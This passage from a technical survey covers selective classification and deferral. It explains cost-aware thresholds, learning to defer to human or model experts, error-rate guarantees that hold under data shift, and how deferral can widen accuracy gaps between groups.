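MSP is best when every image is familiar, but SIRC overtakes it before foreign images reach 3% of the total, and energy does so at about 30%. Treating the acceptance of a foreign image as a more serious error has a similar effect to making foreign images more common. If accepting one were as bad as four ordinary errors, energy would already match MSP at 100 foreign images. These figures are averages over the nine sets, and the type of foreign image also matters. Xia and Bouganis found that energy and ViM beat MSP on foreign images very different from the familiar ones, once these were common enough, but never on similar ones.

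An operator can also set one threshold on MSP and another on a detection score, and accept a prediction only if it passes both. Li and colleagues found that adding a score based on distance to the class averages lowered AURC on ImageNet by 21% when the images from unknown classes were very different from the known ones, and by 6% when they were similar. These figures are optimistic because the calculation uses the test data to pick the best pair of thresholds at each coverage.

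A more realistic trial used a CIFAR-100 network and ReAct, a detection score that limits unusually large feature values. The metric was F1, which here balances the accuracy of the accepted predictions against the share of familiar images that the system accepts and classifies correctly. With handwritten digits as the foreign images and thresholds chosen on the test data, F1 rose from 27.2 with MSP alone to 31.9 with MSP and ReAct together. When the thresholds were chosen using CIFAR-10 photographs as the foreign images and then tested on digits, F1 rose only from 24.4 to 26.0.

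## Setting the threshold: costs, guarantees and who gets deferred

Chow's rule uses a single threshold because it treats all errors as equally serious. A missed tumour, however, usually does more harm than a false alarm. When some errors do more harm than others, it is no longer enough for a confidence score to rank predictions correctly, because the threshold depends on the score's numerical value.

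### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Let r be the probability that a prediction is wrong, C the cost of that kind of error and h the cost of a review. As in Chow's rule, deferral to a reviewer who is always right is cheaper when the expected cost of acting exceeds the cost of the review:

r × C > h, or equivalently r > h / C

With two classes, the predicted class determines which error is possible, so each predicted class has its own threshold.

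Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, apply this rule to a classifier that predicts from weather and river flow whether the Columbia River is warmer than 18°C on a given day. Water that warm can harm salmon. Yu and colleagues assume illustrative costs of 100 units for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for an expert review. With these costs, the system should defer a "safe" prediction when its chance of error exceeds 1/100, and a "too warm" prediction when it exceeds 1/3.

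| Prediction | Chance of error | Expected cost of acting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 0.005 | 0.50 | act |
| safe | 0.02 | 2.00 | defer |
| too warm | 0.30 | 0.90 | act |
| too warm | 0.40 | 1.20 | defer |

The system defers a prediction with 98% confidence and acts on one with 70%, which no single threshold on MSP can achieve.

The table also shows why calibration matters. Suppose a badly calibrated classifier reports the square of each error probability. The ranking by confidence stays the same, but the expected cost falls from 2.00 to 0.04 for the "safe" prediction, which has a 0.02 chance of error, and from 0.90 to 0.27 for the "too warm" prediction, which has a 0.30 chance. The system would then act on both, and an operator with time for only one review would check the "too warm" prediction, even though the "safe" one has the higher true expected cost.

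Changing a prediction sometimes has a lower expected cost than deferring it. If p is the probability of warm water, the expected cost is 100p for calling the day safe and 3(1 − p) for calling it too warm. Both equal 2.91 at p = 0.029. A review that costs 1 has the lowest expected cost for any p between 0.01 and 0.667. If a review cost more than 2.91, the operator should never ask for one and should issue a warning whenever p exceeds 0.029.

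### A better ranking that cost more

Yu and colleagues trained a group of tree-based classifiers on August to November days before 2011 and tested it on 1,208 days from 2015 onwards. It classified 92.7% of them correctly. They then compared Chow's rule, which uses the classifier's own probability, with a separate model that estimates the chance of error. The error model combines six kinds of signal, including confidence, disagreement among the classifiers and distance from the training data. The costs below assume the reviewer is never wrong.

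| Policy | AUROC for errors | Days reviewed | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | – | 0% | about 2.6 |
| Warning threshold adjusted for costs, no review | – | 0% | 0.596 |
| Learned error model | 0.889 | 44.0% | 0.567 |
| Chow's rule | 0.869 | 31.0% | 0.416 |

The learned model ranked errors better, but its average daily cost was 0.151 higher than that of Chow's rule. Extra reviews account for 0.130 of the difference. The remaining 0.021 is too small to interpret, since one missed warm day adds 0.083 to the average.

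The extra reviews probably come from the threshold of 0.01. Yu and colleagues fitted the error model to 1,195 days, and the classifier was wrong on about 98 of them. We would expect one error in 200 days with a 0.5% risk and four in 200 days with a 2% risk, a difference too small to distinguish the two groups reliably with these data. Yet the cost rule defers the 2% days and not the 0.5% days. This weakness barely affects AUROC, which averages over all pairs of right and wrong predictions.

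The learned model had a lower cost than Chow's rule on six of 12 other classifiers. A simpler correction that used only the confidence and the predicted class also beat Chow's rule on six. Its average cost was 0.008 per day lower than the learned model's, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the learned model's benefit therefore seems to come from recalibrating each predicted class separately, and little from the additional signals.

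Yu and colleagues also applied the Columbia River classifier to ten other river stations, where its error rate ranged from 33.6% to 82.8%. Their system measures how far each day's inputs are from the training data. If a day is further away than 95% of the training days, the system sets its estimated chance of error to at least 0.5. Acting then has an expected loss of at least 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so deferring to a perfect reviewer, with a loss of 1, is always better.

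This detector flagged every day at all ten stations, so the system sent every day to review, at a cost of 1 per day. That policy had the lowest cost at eight stations. Reviewing everything is a safe fallback, but it makes the classifier unnecessary. When Yu and colleagues fixed the share of days reviewed at half and assumed a 95% accurate reviewer, the average cost was 1.773 with their system, 1.778 with Chow's rule and 1.865 with no review. The system correctly identified the rivers as unfamiliar but did not identify which days most needed review.

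### When the reviewer makes mistakes

If the reviewer is right with probability a, deferring a day costs

1 + (1 − a) × [100p + 3(1 − p)]

This assumes the reviewer is equally accurate on warm and cool days. Acting on the least certain "too warm" prediction, with p just above 0.5, has an expected cost of 1.5. Sending it to a 95% accurate reviewer costs 1 + 0.05 × 51.5, or about 3.6, because the reviewer might overrule a correct warning at a cost of 100. Deferring a "too warm" prediction can lower the expected cost only if the reviewer is more than 99% accurate. For "safe" predictions, the threshold rises only slightly, from 0.010 to 0.012.

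If accuracy is the only concern, deferral helps when the reviewer is more accurate than the classifier on the deferred cases. That was a high bar in the salmon study, where the classifier was right on 93% of the deferred days because the low threshold for "safe" predictions sent many correct ones to review. In simulations, a 90% accurate reviewer lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while a 95% accurate one raised it to 93.6%. A hospital that knows only its radiologists' average accuracy cannot make this comparison, because the deferred scans may be harder than average.

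### Deferring to a second model or an uneven expert

Experts are also better at some cases than at others. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the best rule for this situation. With c for the fixed cost of asking the expert, the system should defer when

P(classifier wrong | x) > P(expert wrong | x) + c

A confidence score estimates only the left side, which can lead to the wrong choice.

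| Case | Chance that the classifier is right | Chance that the expert is right | Gain from deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.28 |

Ranking by confidence defers case A first, although deferring case B would prevent more than five times as many errors.

In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) study cascades, in which a small model passes difficult inputs to a larger one. They prove that ranking inputs by the first model's true chance of being right is optimal when it gives the same order as ranking them by the gain from deferral. The two orders match whenever the second model is equally accurate on every input, as a perfect reviewer is. In their tests on ordinary ImageNet and CIFAR-100, deferral rules that accounted for the second model did little or no better than confidence alone.

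Confidence did worse in three other tests:

- The second model was a dog specialist, trained on all the dog photographs in ImageNet but only 2% or 4% of the others. Confidence sent it doubtful photographs of every kind, including many on which it was worse than the first model.
- Some CIFAR-100 classes had random training labels. Both models did badly on these classes, so deferring their images wasted computation.
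- Most classes had few training images but were as common as the rest in the test. The larger model coped better with the rare classes, and a learned rule could send those images to it.

Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a small network to predict the gain using only the first model's probabilities, so that the second model need not run on every input. Training it requires held-out cases with the correct label and both models' answers. The network had hidden layers of only 64 and 16 units, but in one test it still overfitted badly and failed to generalise to new images.

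The classifier and the deferral rule can also be trained together. Narasimhan and colleagues found that common methods for this damage the classifier when asking the expert has a fixed cost, because the training loss then acts like strong label smoothing. Suppose there are 100 classes, the fixed cost is 0.1 and the expert is wrong about an input whose class is certain. With one popular loss, the best possible output gives the correct class a probability of (1 + 0.1) / (1 + 100 × 0.1) = 0.10 instead of 1. They recommend training the classifier without the fixed cost and adding the deferral rule afterwards. If the developer also estimates the expert's chance of error on each input, the operator can later change c without retraining.

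Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, estimate the comparison in a different way. They weight every case by exp(−loss/γ), once with the classifier's loss and once with the expert's, where γ controls how sharply the weights fall. Each set of weights emphasises the cases that one of the two handles well. If the losses are averages over an input's possible labels, the ratio of the weights is

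exp(−(classifier's loss − expert's loss) / γ)

The ratio is small when the classifier's expected loss is much higher than the expert's, so deferring cases with a small ratio is the same rule as before. Because in practice there is usually only one label per input, the method that Soen and colleagues train uses the loss on that label, and in general it only approximates the rule.

Tests of the density-ratio method used pairs of image networks on CIFAR-100 and medical images. On clean data, all the methods performed similarly, including plain confidence. With noisy labels, rare classes or a specialist as the expert, the density-ratio method usually came first or second. Directly predicting which model would be right did better in two of these tests but failed badly in a third, where one version of the density-ratio method also lost accuracy. The density-ratio method's main advantage is therefore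 its consistency.

All these methods are harder to apply to human experts, because the developer needs the experts' answers on a representative set of labelled cases, including easy ones that the system would never defer. Without such data, the practical choice is to defer based on the model's confidence.

### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

An operator who cannot quantify the harm of an error may instead require that, for example, at most 2% of the kept predictions are wrong. If the threshold is set so that 2% of the kept held-out cases are wrong, the true error rate is about as likely to be above 2% as below it. Geifman and El-Yaniv give a procedure that limits the chance of exceeding the target to a chosen value δ.

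The developer sorts m held-out cases by confidence and starts with a threshold in the middle. If the threshold keeps n cases and k of them are wrong, the upper bound b on the true error rate is the solution of

Σ C(n, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / log₂ m

where the sum runs from j = 0 to k, C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n, and log₂ m is rounded up. The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer errors if the true rate were b. If b is below the target, the procedure tries a lower threshold, which keeps more cases. Otherwise it tries a higher one. Each step halves the remaining range, so there are log₂ m steps, and each gets an equal share of δ.

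Take 1,000 held-out cases, a target of 2% and δ = 0.05. There are ten steps, each with a share of 0.005. If none of the kept cases is wrong, the equation becomes (1 − b)ⁿ = 0.005, and b falls below 2% once

n > log 0.005 / log 0.98 = 262.3

The developer therefore needs at least 263 kept cases with no errors. With one error the minimum rises to 369, and with five it is about 700, an observed error rate of only 0.7%.

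The proof has a small gap because it treats each threshold as fixed, even though the labels influence which thresholds the search visits. A cautious developer can list 100 thresholds before looking at the labels and assign δ/100 to each. This raises the minimum number of cases from 263 to 377.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure with MSP and δ = 0.001, using about 5,000 held-out images for each CIFAR dataset and 25,000 for ImageNet. The table shows results on separate test images.

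| Data and network | Coverage, target 2% | Error | Coverage, target 5% | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 84.7% | 1.5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 21.3% | 1.9% | 44.5% | 4.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 1.6% | 48.8% | 4.7% |

The test error was below the target in all 38 reported settings. The procedure's guarantee holds with any confidence score, but a score that ranks errors badly reduces the coverage the system can reach.

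### Guarantees after the data change

The calculation assumes that new cases come from the same source as the held-out ones. If the data change, the error rate at the chosen threshold can take any value. A limit on the error rate also sets no minimum for coverage, so a system can meet the limit by deferring almost every case.

*Certify or Refuse* addresses both problems under covariate shift. The operator sets a maximum error rate and a minimum coverage. The procedure either returns a threshold that meets both on the new data with high probability, or returns none. It sorts inputs into groups fixed in advance and weights the old labelled cases by how much more common their group has become. The weighted cases give an upper bound on the error rate on the new data, with an extra margin for errors in the weights. Unlabelled new cases give a lower bound on coverage.

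Coverage targets close to the highest achievable level require far more data. Suppose the highest coverage possible at the required error rate is 70%. Raising the target from 60% to 65% halves the distance to that limit and roughly quadruples the number of labelled and unlabelled cases needed.

The procedure approved a threshold in only eight of 1,024 simulated settings, and it never approved one that violated either guarantee. A version given the true weights approved a threshold in 583. In one setting, the procedure needed about 1,050,000 examples to approve a threshold reliably with estimated weights, and about 16,000 with known ones. Failure to approve a threshold is therefore weak evidence that the target cannot be met.

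The refusals were probably right in a test on real text. The old data were questions about Wikipedia articles, and the new data were questions about news stories. The test required an error rate of at most 10% and coverage of at least 60%. The procedure refused in all 2,000 trials with two language models. Labels for the new questions later suggested that, at a 10% error rate, Llama-3-8B could answer only about 5% of them and DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 21%. A simpler method without the safety margins approved a threshold for Llama in 99.9% of trials, and 27.8% of the answers it kept were wrong.

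The guarantee holds only if the frequency of every input within a group has changed by the same factor. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. *Certify or Refuse* proves that if the developer knows only an upper limit on how much more common any input has become, no procedure can work in every case, however much data it uses.

### Accuracy gaps between groups

Even a valid guarantee covers only the average over all kept cases. Jones and colleagues found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that deferral can improve this average while widening the accuracy gap between groups of people or images. According to a Stanford AI Lab summary, average accuracy rose reliably on five datasets as the system deferred more cases, but accuracy on the kept cases fell in some groups.

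The explanation involves how confidence is distributed within each group. Give every prediction a signed score whose size is the confidence, with a plus sign if the prediction is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. Suppose the scores in a group follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1. Among predictions with confidence t, the odds of being right are then

density at +t / density at −t = exp(2μt)

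If μ is positive, the group's accuracy without deferral is above 50% and more confident predictions are more often right. If μ is negative, accuracy is below 50% and more confident predictions are more often wrong, so raising the threshold lowers accuracy on the kept cases. Jones and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for symmetric distributions.

In an invented example, μ is 1.5 for the larger group and −0.25 for the smaller one, and the confidence threshold is 1.

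| | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Accuracy without deferral | 93.3% | 40.1% | 88.0% |
| Coverage | 69.8% | 33.2% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy on kept cases | 99.1% | 31.8% | 95.7% |

Accuracy as low as 40% can arise when a classifier relies on a misleading feature. For example, a classifier that recognises waterbirds by the water behind them may misclassify waterbirds on land with high confidence. A group that starts above 50% can also fall behind. At the same threshold, a group with 60% accuracy would reach only 68%, which cuts its error rate by about a fifth, while the larger group's error rate falls by more than four fifths.

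Whether deferral harms the smaller group depends partly on the measure. Wrong automatic decisions fall from 60% to 23% of all the smaller group's cases. But they fall from 6.7% to 0.6% of the larger group's, so the smaller group's risk rises from 9 times the larger group's to about 36 times. Two thirds of the smaller group also have to wait for a review, which helps them only if the reviewer does better than the classifier.

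Jones and colleagues found that deferral improved accuracy in every group when they used models trained to have similar accuracy across groups, but this requires retraining. *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* (2021) proves that deferral also helps every group under a condition called sufficiency. A confidence score meets this condition if predictions with the same score are equally likely to be right whichever group the case belongs to. If that likelihood rises with the score, a higher threshold removes the least reliable predictions in every group. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (Shah, 2021) reports the same problem for systems that predict a number instead of a class, and shows that features satisfying sufficiency avoid it.

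A developer with a finished classifier can at least plot a separate risk-coverage curve for each group. Calibrating each group separately can bring the scores closer to sufficiency, but the system must know each new case's group. Guaranteeing an error rate for each group also takes much more data. If a group supplies 100 of the 1,000 held-out cases, Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure with δ = 0.05 cannot guarantee an error rate below 4.8% for that group, even if all 100 predictions are right.
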